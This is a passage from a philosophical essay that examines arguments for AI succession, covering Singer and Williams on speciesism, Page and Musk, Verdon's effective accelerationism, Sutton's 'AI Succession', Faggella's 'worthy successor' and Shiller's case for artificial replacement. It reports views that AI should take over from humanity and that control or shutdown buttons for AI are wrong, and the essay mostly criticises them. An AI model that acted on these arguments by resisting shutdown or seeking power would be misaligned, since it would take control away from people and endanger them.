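Singer's argument is also hard to combine with the view Metz and colleagues attribute to Page, that different intelligences will compete and the best will win. If equality doesn't depend on intelligence, a superintelligence's pain matters no more than equally bad pain in a person of low intelligence. Singer does think that killing a self-aware being is worse than killing one that isn't, and an advocate of the view attributed to Page might try to build on this. But nearly all adults are self-aware, and being more self-aware than they are would not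 obviously give a machine a greater right to live.

### Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to humanity

Musk says he answered Page, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." He accepted the description and denied anything was wrong with it. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already defended the same attitude much more carefully in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from late in his life.

Williams thinks that the idea of a cosmic point of view, from which humans are either important or unimportant, is left over from religion. People who feel that the size of the universe makes their lives absurd believe that human activities fail a test of cosmic significance, but in his view there is no such test. Humans can therefore care more about humans without claiming that humans matter more to the universe.

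A critic will answer that racists could say the same about their own race. Williams replies that when racists had to justify themselves, they seldom just pointed to a person's race. They claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, and these claims were false. "It's a human being," however, seems to work as a reason without any such support. Someone who hears that there are human beings in a burning building sends help without first checking how rational or self-aware they are.

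Singer would look at those individual characteristics instead. Williams asks why rationality and self-awareness should count when being human doesn't. If the answer is that people value them, people also value being human. If the answer is that it's simply better for the universe to contain them, the cosmic point of view has come back. Page's talk of cosmic evolution is open to the same objection, since he has to say for whom the next step would be better. (The appeal to evolution has problems of its own, which belong with Richard Sutton and the effective accelerationists.)

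Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid humanity of its prejudices and some of its culture. Some people collaborate on principle, while others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". After studying human history, the aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?" He doubts that the principled collaborators could refuse to go along, because they might see any reluctance as one more selfish prejudice.

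He was writing about aliens, but his example applies at least as well to a superintelligence. It also illustrates a point that Singer's argument can leave out, which is that a person asked to agree to the end of humanity for the sake of something better may reasonably refuse, even if they can't find a mistake in the calculation.

This loyalty doesn't require contempt for machines. *Slandering Speciesism* points out that people have treated being human as sufficient for full moral status but never as necessary, and have always imagined other species they would accept as equals, such as the customers of the cantina in *Star Wars*. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, likewise defends Williams while allowing that a non-human could sometimes have a status equal to or higher than a human's.

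### Could the same argument excuse racism?

Grau sets out the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's objections to Williams. Savulescu argues that the difference between racism and the human prejudice is an accident of history, since a racist could drop the false claims about intelligence and just say "he's one of us". Williams therefore needs to explain why that reason is good enough when "us" means humans but not when it means white people. The philosopher Jeff McMahan writes in *Bernard Williams A Reminiscence* that he had long assumed Williams must have good arguments for eating meat, and was disappointed to discover that the case rested on loyalty to one's own kind.

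Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and never claimed that the difference proves the human prejudice innocent. He adds that concern for humanity is at least as basic as any value people might use to justify it, so it isn't surprising that attempts to justify it fail. This is right but incomplete, because a racist's loyalty might be just as basic to the racist, and how deeply someone holds an attitude doesn't show whether it is fair to the people it excludes.

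Williams has a better answer. He accepts that group loyalty often comes with lies, coercion and violence, and that people may criticise it on those grounds. He also notes that victims of racism can speak for themselves and demand a justification, whereas other animals never will, so humans will always have to act as their trustees. This explains quite well why racism is worse than preferring humans to pigs, but it helps much less with AI. A machine that had interests and could argue for them could demand a justification just as people do, and "you're not one of us" would then sound much more like the racist's reply.

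Philosophers still disagree about speciesism. Shelly Kagan has proposed a middle position, that what matters is being a person or having had the potential to become one. Singer replies that Kagan has misunderstood his argument, according to BioEdge (2025). Kagan's position would protect human infants, but it would also protect any machine that counted as a person, so it gives Musk no reason to rank humans above such a machine.

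Whether Singer or Williams is right matters less to the dispute between Page and Musk than either man's language suggests. Followers of both philosophers would object to machines that killed everyone. They would object because of what the victims would lose, and a follower of Williams would also object out of loyalty to humanity. They would disagree about a conscious machine that wanted to live peacefully alongside people and asked for equal treatment. Singer's argument is stronger in that case, which Musk's reported reply to Page doesn't address.

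### What the founders believed and what they built

Tegmark guessed in 2017 that if superintelligent digital life takes over the universe in his lifetime, it will be because of Page's decisions. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier said more recently that few people believe humans should get out of AI's way, but those few occupy "stations of great influence" (Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*). Landymore writes that Page "may be" one of them.

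There is little evidence that Page's cosmic views shaped Google. Google had plenty of commercial reasons to buy the best AI laboratory it could find, and Hassabis, by Musk's account, had been warning people about the dangers of AI. The effect of Musk's beliefs is easier to trace, though he may have had other motives too. He gave OpenAI at least $38 million and helped recruit its leading scientist.

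Musk says OpenAI's purpose was to catch up with Google. After leaving OpenAI, he started xAI in 2023, so his opposition to Page helped put two more companies in the AI race. During the trial, the judge called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks his lawyers described.

Musk could argue in his defense that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so it should be someone who cares about people. Tegmark's book opens with a fictional team of engineers who secretly build one for this reason. The argument has some merit, but every competitor can use it against every other. Musk used it against Page, and by 2026 he and Altman were each telling a court that the other couldn't be trusted.

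On his first day of testimony, Musk also said that AI might be smarter than any human as soon as 2027. He compared it to a very clever child, whom parents can't control once it has grown up but can teach to be honest and good. Page had argued for letting digital minds be free. Musk thought the danger was much greater than Page did, but his comparison implies that he too was relying on the machines to behave well.

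## Effective accelerationism, Richard Sutton and the appeal to evolution

Page never wrote down his case for calling digital life the next step in cosmic evolution, but Guillaume Verdon and Richard Sutton have publicly argued for something similar. Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google, argues from thermodynamics that people should build AI faster. Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, bases his argument on the history of the universe and concludes that people should stop trying to control AI.

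Verdon wrote as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". That month he and three other pseudonymous writers published a newsletter. In July he and one of them, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which sets out the physics behind e/acc.

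### From heat to superintelligence

The argument in the *Notes* runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter that receives a steady supply of energy rearranges itself to capture more of it and turn it into heat.
2. Living things copy themselves because more copies use up energy faster.
3. Intelligence is a quicker form of the same adaptation, since it lets living things spot new resources.
4. Companies, states and markets adapt in this way on a larger scale, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
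5. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations.
6. People should speed the process up, mainly by leaving markets free to develop AI.

beff adds that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". This sets it apart from transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings with technology. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist, and thinks that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars.

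Someone can have no allegiance to biology without wanting people dead, but the argument gives no reason to keep people alive if machines turn out to be better at capturing energy. Verdon compares loyalty to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. He adds that humans would not exist if every ancestral species had been scared of new branches on the family tree. That may be so, but a Neanderthal who foresaw *Homo sapiens* would still have had good reason to be scared.

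Verdon dismisses the worry that the successors might be "zombies", highly intelligent but unable to feel anything. He suggests that consciousness arises naturally once intelligence is great enough, and that zombies would lose out to conscious competitors. He offers no evidence for this, and chess programs, which hardly anyone thinks are conscious, have beaten grandmasters for decades. If he is wrong, the winning civilisation could have no conscious members.

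### What Jeremy England's physics shows

Verdon takes the first step from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the process dissipative adaptation. England builds on an equation about paths, meaning the sequences of states that a system can pass through. As *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) sets it out, with slightly different symbols,

(chance of a path) / (chance of its exact reverse) = e^(Q / kT),

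where Q is the heat the path gives off, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. A path that gives off 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times likelier than the same path run backwards. This is why nobody sees a smashed egg put itself back together.

The equation compares a path only with its own reverse. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of taking a path that gives off 10 kT, and a 1% chance of taking a different path that gives off 2 kT. Both fit the equation if the chance of the reverse is about one in 22 trillion for the first and one in 740 for the second. The path that gives off less heat is still ten million times more likely. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* makes the general point, and describes dissipative adaptation as "still somewhat controversial" for this reason. Verdon therefore applies the exponent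 to a comparison the equation doesn't make when he writes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy.

England also argues, in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), that strongly driven systems should tend to pass through organised states that are unusually good at absorbing and releasing energy from their particular source. But the title of *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) suggests that this tendency isn't universal. The 2014 argument also makes no reference to natural selection, and predicts adaptation whether or not anything in the system can reproduce. The ripples that wind makes in sand are a kind of order in a driven system, but they don't develop intelligence.

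England addressed copying separately in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012). Copying is hard to reverse, so it must give off a minimum amount of heat, allowing for changes inside the system. According to *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019), England calculated this heat for a self-replicating molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Reproduction requires giving off some heat, but giving off more is not an advantage in itself.

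The step from heat to intelligence is weaker still. A human brain uses about 14 watts per kilogram, while burning wood gives off a few thousand. Evolution has produced brains, and the most intelligent animal today is far more intelligent than any animal of 500 million years ago. But bacteria have thrived without brains for over three billion years. Life also began with no intelligence, so random variation could only raise the maximum, even without a general upward trend.

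England's work may still help to explain how life began. Even a sympathetic account of the movement, Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, predicts that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the physics did show a trend towards intelligence, it would not follow that people should advance it. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor may be right that her body will return them to the soil, but she should still get her treatment.

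The universe has many tendencies, so people who want to side with it still have to choose which ones to support. Stars burn out, species die off and buildings fall down. Verdon picks out the growth of civilisation because he thinks it is good, so his conclusion rests on that judgement rather than on the physics. Most people would agree with the judgement up to a point.

Verdon's argument also has a problem with how strong he claims the trend is. If the universe favours smarter civilisations exponentially, a few regulators can't do much harm. But Verdon fears they can do serious harm, which would mean that the outcome depends on what people choose, and that they need a reason for their choice.

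Growth in energy use can't be the whole reason, if only because it has to stop, and somebody would have to say what the energy was for long before it did. Tushnet's *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?* quotes a calculation by the writer Adam Becker that if energy use keeps growing at its present rate, humanity will need the output of every star in the observable universe within 3,700 years.

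A defender can answer that it is for a vast number of conscious, intelligent beings. This is the quantity argument again, and it brings e/acc very close to longtermism. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* puts the two "about an inch apart" on a five-foot map of ideologies. They differ mainly on the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, to which Verdon gives a "zero or near zero probability".

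Under Bostrom's trade-off, hurrying for the sake of a billion-year future makes sense only if a year of safety work would lower the risk by less than about one part in a billion.

Some estimates of zero also depend on what counts as doom. According to Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the techno-optimist Prakash Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" because AIs will have to compete in a market and someone has to pay for every data centre. Yet he gives a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by the same date. Many people would call that doom, or would at least want to know whether humans had consented to it.

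### Sutton's inevitable succession

Sutton's argument doesn't use England's physics. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. He gave his keynote *AI Succession* in July 2023, according to a list of his talks on the blog fishpoint. A few weeks earlier, he had discussed the control of AI at a conference in Toronto. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he thought it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AIs autonomy one day. He would treat some of them as citizens instead of tools, though he made exceptions for machines such as self-driving cars.

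He gave the clearest version of the argument to Patel in 2025:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree about how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans with AI enhancements, is inevitable.

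The first and last steps are the most doubtful. Nobody ran the world in 1987 either, yet countries agreed that year to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. This is only modest encouragement, because superintelligence would be much more tempting than aerosol propellants. The last step is doubtful because the most intelligent people don't usually run countries. Sutton could reply that a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, and chimpanzees don't control anything that humans want. That seems plausible for machines with their own goals and the freedom to pursue them. It is less obviously true of machines whose makers have limited both, so the last step partly assumes that the attempt at control will fail.

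Even if all four steps are right, they don't establish when succession will happen. Everyone dies eventually, but people still have reason to avoid dying early. Succession could also mean that people gradually choose to enhance themselves over several centuries, or that a machine kills everybody in 2035. Sutton accepts that the outcome could be good or bad. So even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that people should be pleased about it, and they can still recommend slower development and research into which machines would be safe.

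Sutton has a separate reason for being pleased. He says that, from the point of view of the universe, history has four great stages: dust gives way to stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it.

This is not reassuring, because developers don't design the inner workings of today's AI. Sutton's own project relies even less on design. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us". Such agents might be more capable than today's, but their makers would be less able to predict what the agents would learn.

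### AIs as children

Sutton often compares AIs to children. In a Wall Street Journal interview that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces, he asked whether parents would want a button that turns their child off if the child does the wrong thing.

This argument has some merit. Parents can't predict or dictate what their children will become, and shouldn't try to. They usually hope their children will surpass them. If an AI had feelings and interests, its makers would owe it a lot, and destroying it for a minor mistake would be cruel.

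Parents can't switch off their children, but societies use police and prisons to restrain dangerous people. A mother who learns that her grown son plans to poison the town's water ought to report him, however proud of him she was. Children also start out weak, share most human feelings, and grow up among millions of people about as strong as they are. A superintelligence might have none of these limits. Most of the people Sutton invites to take pride in their digital offspring already have children or grandchildren, who also want a future.

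Patel objected that calling the next generation family doesn't settle whether to hand it power, since Nazis were human too. He suggested that people should give AIs good values, as parents do, without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. There may not be, but parents can teach a toddler not to bite without universal agreement on values.

Sutton then said that any change should be voluntary, not imposed. This is the most important part of his position, and it's hard to reconcile with the rest. A change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and to refuse succession they would need a way to stop machines from taking power, which is a form of control. If eight billion people each had a real choice, many would presumably refuse.

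He has also said that if humans were keeping the universe from being the best it could be, their extinction might be "OK". That condition would be hard to meet, and he may have meant the remark only as a concession in principle. But he can't both require consent and treat the quality of the universe as a good enough reason to do without it.

His political proposal has a similar difficulty. He wants "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. Such cooperation works best when each side has something the other needs and neither can take it. But according to the fourth step of his own argument, resources and power will end up with the most intelligent machines, so humans would be cooperating with something that no longer needed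 them.

According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton told a Shanghai audience in September 2025 that the fear of AI is exaggerated, and that people and organisations who benefit from this fear encourage it. Some of them probably do, but people who sell AI also benefit from confidence in it, and neither motive shows how dangerous AI is.

### The case without the cosmos

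Much of the *Notes* would survive without the physics. Verdon argues that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic economy, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that one corrupt person at the top can do enormous damage. A defender could start from there:

1. Technological growth has made people healthier and richer, and AI can continue it.
2. Nobody knows in advance which uses of AI will help most, so many people should be free to experiment.
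3. Whoever alone controlled powerful AI could dominate everyone else, so many people should have access to it.
4. Governments should therefore let AI develop quickly and in the open.

This is close to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the investor Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. He argues that regulation has demoralised human ingenuity, and that the only way forward is to develop and adopt new technology faster, especially AI. He named Beff Jezos as a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. But Andreessen's case for technology appeals to its benefits for people rather than to entropy. He describes a future in which 50 billion people settle other planets, and Mother Jones quotes his claim that technological innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic".

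If an AI industry tripled the world's energy use and left most people hungry, that would be progress according to the thermodynamic argument but a disaster according to the restated one, because growth was supposed to feed people. The restated argument is therefore about human welfare. It can't justify replacing people, and anyone who makes it has to give it up wherever faster AI would leave people worse off.

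Dismissing it for that reason would be a mistake, because central control has a poor record and a monopoly on superintelligence would be frightening.

Its weak point is the second step, which Verdon supports with Ronald Fisher's theorem from genetics that average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies within a population. If half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, the average is two, and it rises to 2.5 in the next generation if offspring take after their parents. But fitness here only means leaving more offspring, so a company that grows by selling something addictive is fit in this sense.

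Experimentation also works only if people survive the failures. When one restaurant in a hundred goes bankrupt, the other 99 learn from it. If a hundred laboratories each ran an independent 1% risk of killing everyone, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving, and nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

In *My techno-optimism* (Vitalik, 2023), Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares Andreessen's hopes for technology but thinks that its direction matters as well as its speed. He argues that some inventions protect people against the dangers of others, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically produce enough protective ones. He and Verdon debated this on a podcast that a16z posted in April, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes Buterin's alternative, d/acc, as accelerating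 more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Buterin and Verdon disagree about how to make a technological future go well, and neither position depends on the universe having a will.

Distrust of central control can also be a reason to oppose superintelligence, since anyone who fears an all-powerful regulator has at least as much reason to fear an all-powerful machine. Meckien (2024), in *Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*, describes the philosopher Sparrow's argument that the arrival of even a friendly superintelligence would be disastrous. Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree whenever they live at someone else's mercy, however kind that person is.

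### Influence on companies and policy

Verdon now runs Extropic, which aims to build the world's most efficient computers. Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Extropic, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The investment supports Verdon's company directly, while the profile shows only sympathy. Sam Altman's post telling Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me" is weaker evidence of sympathy, since OpenAI had plenty of commercial reasons to move fast.

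Vox also reports that Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion", and Vox counts it as part of a growing successionist movement. Some accelerationists fit that description, including one who goes by Lumpenspace. According to Shapira, in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Lumpenspace gives a 30% chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity and is fine with it. He doesn't expect it to fill the universe with paperclips, because that would be "boring", but his finding it boring isn't evidence that a superintelligence would.

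Effective accelerationism is connected to government mostly through investors. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was largely the work of David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, who had worked at Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (Fortune, 2025). A reporter for Fortune called the launch a victory lap for the "accelerationists". *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the firm as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional aides, and an advocate of minimal regulation.

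That is good evidence of the firm's influence, but much weaker evidence of e/acc's. Andreessen Horowitz manages $90 billion and has invested in dozens of AI companies, so it would want light regulation even without the theory of dissipative adaptation. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) accuses the movement of subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative "framed as inevitable". The charge fits the *Notes* quite well, but it fits an investor's case for deregulation less well, because investors usually promise jobs and national strength.

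The investors' influence has limits too. Sacks has left his White House post, though he co-chairs the president's science council and a new $100 million group supports him, according to AllMind's *Inside David Sacks' new role shaping Trump's AI agenda*. The same report mentions growing resistance from Republicans and voters, and 404 Media's headline calls Trump a "decel", the movement's insult for people who want to slow down. Narayanan had "e/acc" in his social media profile before he decided that the movement wasn't for him. He still argues that the risk is zero.

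## Daniel Faggella's proposal for a worthy successor to humanity

Verdon trusts competition to produce conscious machines, and Sutton expects power to pass to whatever is most intelligent. Daniel Faggella, who founded Emerj, a market research company that studies how businesses use AI, sets a stricter standard. He believes that humanity has a moral duty to eventually create minds greater than its own, provided that they deserve to take over. He calls such a mind a worthy successor. It would be so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself", according to a Wired report that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpts.

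In May 2024 Faggella explained the idea to the interviewer Gus Docker in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*. When Docker asked whether this duty meant racing to build superintelligence immediately, Faggella replied, "Not at all."

### Undiscovered goods and the torch of life

Faggella takes two terms from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. *Conatus* is the drive of every living thing to go on existing, and *potentia* is the whole set of powers it can use to do so. Shells, eyesight, flight and language are all potentia, and at one time none of them existed on Earth. From this history he draws a conclusion about what is good:

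1. Everything people value, such as romantic love or painting, became possible only because living things gained new powers. A sea snail can't aim at any of it.
2. Most of the powers that minds could have do not exist yet.
3. The best things that minds could experience or achieve have therefore probably not appeared yet either.
4. Humanity should eventually create minds that can discover them.

The third step is plausible, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had reached the highest possible good with *Homo sapiens*. But new powers have also made new evils possible. Unlike sea snails, humans can fall in love, but they can also run torture chambers. Greater powers lead to greater goods only if whoever has them wants the right things. The argument also gives humans no reason to step aside, since new minds could explore new goods while people kept enjoying the old ones.

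Faggella argues separately that life needs a stronger guardian to survive. An asteroid, a supervolcano or, in the distant future, the ageing sun could destroy it, and so could hostile aliens, whom he compares to an opponent playing the black pieces in chess. More capable minds could live in more places and survive more dangers. This is a good reason to want better technology, but people could use powerful machines for protection without putting them in charge, unless such machines are impossible to control. If they are, a superintelligence might itself be the hostile opponent.

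### What would make a machine worthy

Faggella calls the idea of worthiness "intentionally subjective" and expects other people to define it differently. His own definition mainly requires that a successor be conscious and that its powers keep growing in new directions instead of serving a single fixed goal. In his view, a machine that spread through space converting everything into solar panels and computers would be a failure, and a worse one if it felt nothing.

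The requirements follow from his arguments. If the machine weren't conscious, nobody would experience the undiscovered goods, and if it had one narrow goal, it would have no reason to look for them.

He would be inclined to hand over "the keys" to a machine that could do the following:

- explain ideas that humans could never have discovered, in terms they could follow, and discuss its own goals
- describe its experiences and let him sample some of them through a device connected to his brain
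- produce a spaceship, or a plate of tuna tartare, out of thin air.

These are odd tests of worthiness. Building a spaceship shows power, which a solar-panel machine might have too. A machine that discusses its goals could be lying about them. The brain device sounds more promising, but it would show only that the machine could cause new experiences in Faggella, as LSD can, though nobody thinks the drug is conscious.

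Faggella's own prediction about machine values is a bigger problem for his proposal. He expects a superintelligence to change its values repeatedly as it improves itself, much as brains changed between the first fish on land and modern humans. He therefore finds it "unbearably unreasonable" to expect concern for human happiness to survive every change. He thinks humanity will probably end after a handover, and hopes for a "blissful attenuation" rather than a violent end.

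But if no value is safe, the successor's interest in rich experience isn't safe either. A machine could pass all of Faggella's tests and within months be turning the planets into solar panels. He could answer that the drive to persist never goes away and will keep producing new powers. But it wouldn't necessarily keep producing consciousness, since he finds the same drive in slime moulds and in the bank JP Morgan, and neither seems to need an inner life to keep going.

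Docker suggested a more hopeful outcome, in which a superintelligence spares humanity so that a stronger machine or an alien civilisation might one day spare it. Kings who let their predecessors retire in peace similarly help to create a custom that may protect them later. Faggella liked the idea but found it too human. He thought such customs last only while they serve whoever holds power, and that a superintelligence might have nothing to gain from this one.

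### What Faggella asks for now

Faggella complains that officials discuss AI policy as if everyone wanted a future in which happy humans are in charge and machines serve them. He sorts the real disagreements on a grid. One axis is the future people want, which could mean preserving humanity as it is, enhancing it while keeping AI at its service, or letting intelligence rise as far above humans as humans are above sea snails. The other axis is how tightly they want to govern progress toward that future. He wants the people who build and regulate AI to say where on the grid they stand, and why.

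He suspects that self-interest explains many of the answers. A company behind in the race will usually want fewer rules, because rules could lock in its rivals' lead, while a company in front has less to lose by being friendlier to regulators.

Faggella is also pessimistic about the AI race because of the developers' interests. A developer who expects a rival to build a superintelligence, which Faggella calls a "sand god", may prefer to build one first even if it will probably kill everybody. He thinks replacing today's executives with better people wouldn't help much, because the replacements would face the same choice. He wants governments to change the incentives by agreeing which kinds of AI research to pursue freely, such as work on diseases, and which to watch closely so that nobody rushes ahead in secret. He thinks the United Nations is the most likely place to negotiate this. He doubts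 that governments will agree before a frightening event forces them to, and isn't sure that an agreement would work.

Faggella and Verdon both hope for minds far beyond human ones, but they want nearly opposite policies. Faggella told Docker that in practice he is more or less a humanist for now.

### The meetings in San Francisco and New York

In June 2025, about 100 AI researchers, philosophers and technologists met in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge for a symposium called "Worthy Successor". Its premise, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), was that AI might become so morally and intellectually superior that it should guide the future of life. Faggella said in his invitation that the event was not about AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

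A second symposium followed at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. Sigal Samuel, who attended for Vox, reports that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. The organisers let her name only the keynote speakers. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told the group that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, though not everyone would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said that he didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. (Jane Austen's novels have outlived her too, but that would have been a poor reason to kill her.)

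The guest list is weak evidence for Samuel's conclusion that the view is becoming highly influential. Employees can attend a talk without agreeing with it, and their attendance is even weaker evidence of the views of their employers, most of which, as Samuel notes, aim to align AI with human values. One guest, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told Carson he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him. But the meetings show that some of the people who build AI are at least willing to consider human extinction an acceptable outcome.

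### Derek Shiller's argument for replacement

Faggella's case is scattered across essays, interviews and social media posts. The philosopher Derek Shiller had already made a tighter argument for a more drastic conclusion in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which the journal *Bioethics* published in 2017. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If people can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it.
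2. People will probably soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they choose.
3. Those beings could have much better lives than humans if the planet's resources went to them instead.
4. Replacing humanity in this way would cost existing people comparatively little.
5. People should therefore arrange for humanity to die out and for artificial beings to take its place.

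Shiller's argument requires weaker assumptions than the argument from quantity. Suppose the Earth can support ten billion lives at a time, either human lives that score 60 on some scale of well-being or artificial lives that score 90. Since the number of lives is the same either way, Shiller doesn't have to claim that more lives are better. He only has to claim that, when two populations of equal size are possible, it is better to bring about the happier one. Anyone who thinks Parfit's wasteful community did wrong has accepted most of what Shiller needs to assume.

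The claim about choosing traits is much weaker. Developers today can't reliably give an AI the character they want, let alone a happy inner life. Shiller could say that he is describing what people should do once they have this ability, but then his argument wouldn't apply to machines built by people who lack it.

His third premise assumes that humans and artificial beings must compete for the same resources. They might on a single crowded planet, but advocates of the cosmic argument usually stress how much lies beyond one planet. If artificial minds took every star in the Virgo Supercluster except the sun, they would give up a ten-trillionth of the energy available. The more resources the future holds, the less anyone gains by removing humans. In Docker's example, a superintelligence takes 90% of the galaxy and leaves 10% for humanity, which is far more than humanity would need.

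The harm to existing people is also easy to underestimate. Even in the gentlest version, in which nobody dies early and people stop having children, many would lose the family they had hoped for. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do would seem pointless to them if they knew that humanity was about to die out. A physicist might be content for machines to finish her work, but a doctor looking for a cure for childhood leukaemia would have nothing left to work towards.

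Some people would also refuse. If one person in a thousand did, that would be about eight million people. Whoever carried out the plan would have to either leave them alone, in which case humanity wouldn't die out, or force them to comply, in which case the harm would no longer be small.

### Handing the future to something that feels nothing

The cosmologist Martin Rees said on Faggella's podcast, *The Trajectory*, that humanity is a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. The episode is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Consciousness isn't a sufficient reason to step aside, since every human conqueror in history was conscious. But if a successor has no experiences, on most views its future contains nobody for whom things could go well.

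Researchers can't ask a language model whether it is conscious and rely on the answer. Models learn from the writing of people who describe their feelings, so a model could produce similar descriptions without feeling anything. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, points out that other pressures also distort the answers. People are more likely to help and protect unmoderated chatbot personas if the personas claim to be conscious. AI companies have an incentive to prevent such claims, and often instruct their models to deny being conscious.

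Another approach is to inspect how a system works. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compiled a list of features that scientific theories connect with consciousness, such as a "workspace" that makes information available to the whole system at once. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features. The list's reliability depends on the theories behind it. In April 2025 *Nature* published an experiment that tested two leading theories against the brain activity of 256 people, and the results conflicted with important predictions of both.

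Later in 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can notice their own internal states. He found the pattern of activity that represented a concept inside a model, added it while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is better evidence than an ordinary conversation, because the model couldn't have copied the answer from human writing. But a machine could monitor itself without feeling anything, as a car does when it detects low oil pressure.

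In January 2026 Shiller and his colleagues at the research group Rethink Priorities published the first results of a model that combines many competing views of consciousness. They found that the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it counted against consciousness in simpler programs. Today's models can do far more, but no experiment has yet shown how to infer feeling from ability.

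Faggella finds it "miserable" that research on consciousness has lagged so far behind AI. At present nobody could apply his most important test with any confidence. The uncertainty also means that people might mistreat machines that do have feelings, which is a good reason for developers to treat AI systems with care, but not a reason to give machines the planet.

### Value to whom?

Samuel objects that value is always value to someone and doesn't come from "some cosmic vantage point." Humans are valuable to humans, so Samuel thinks it makes little sense to tell them they should disappear because something more valuable could exist. Williams made much the same complaint about the cosmic point of view.

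A successionist can accept that value is always value to someone and reply that a conscious AI would be someone. Its life could be good for it, just as a person's life is good for that person. If such an AI already exists and can suffer, Samuel's principle is no reason to ignore it.

The principle is more effective against replacement. Creating a successor that destroys humanity would take away everything billions of people care about, while not creating one would leave no machine worse off, since the machine would never have existed. A successionist like Page therefore has to appeal to the impersonal view.

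Samuel accepts that humans may look quite different in a thousand or a million years, and she criticises humanists who treat human nature as fixed. Her objection therefore allows a great deal of change, as long as people have reason to want it for themselves.

### Preferring one's own kind

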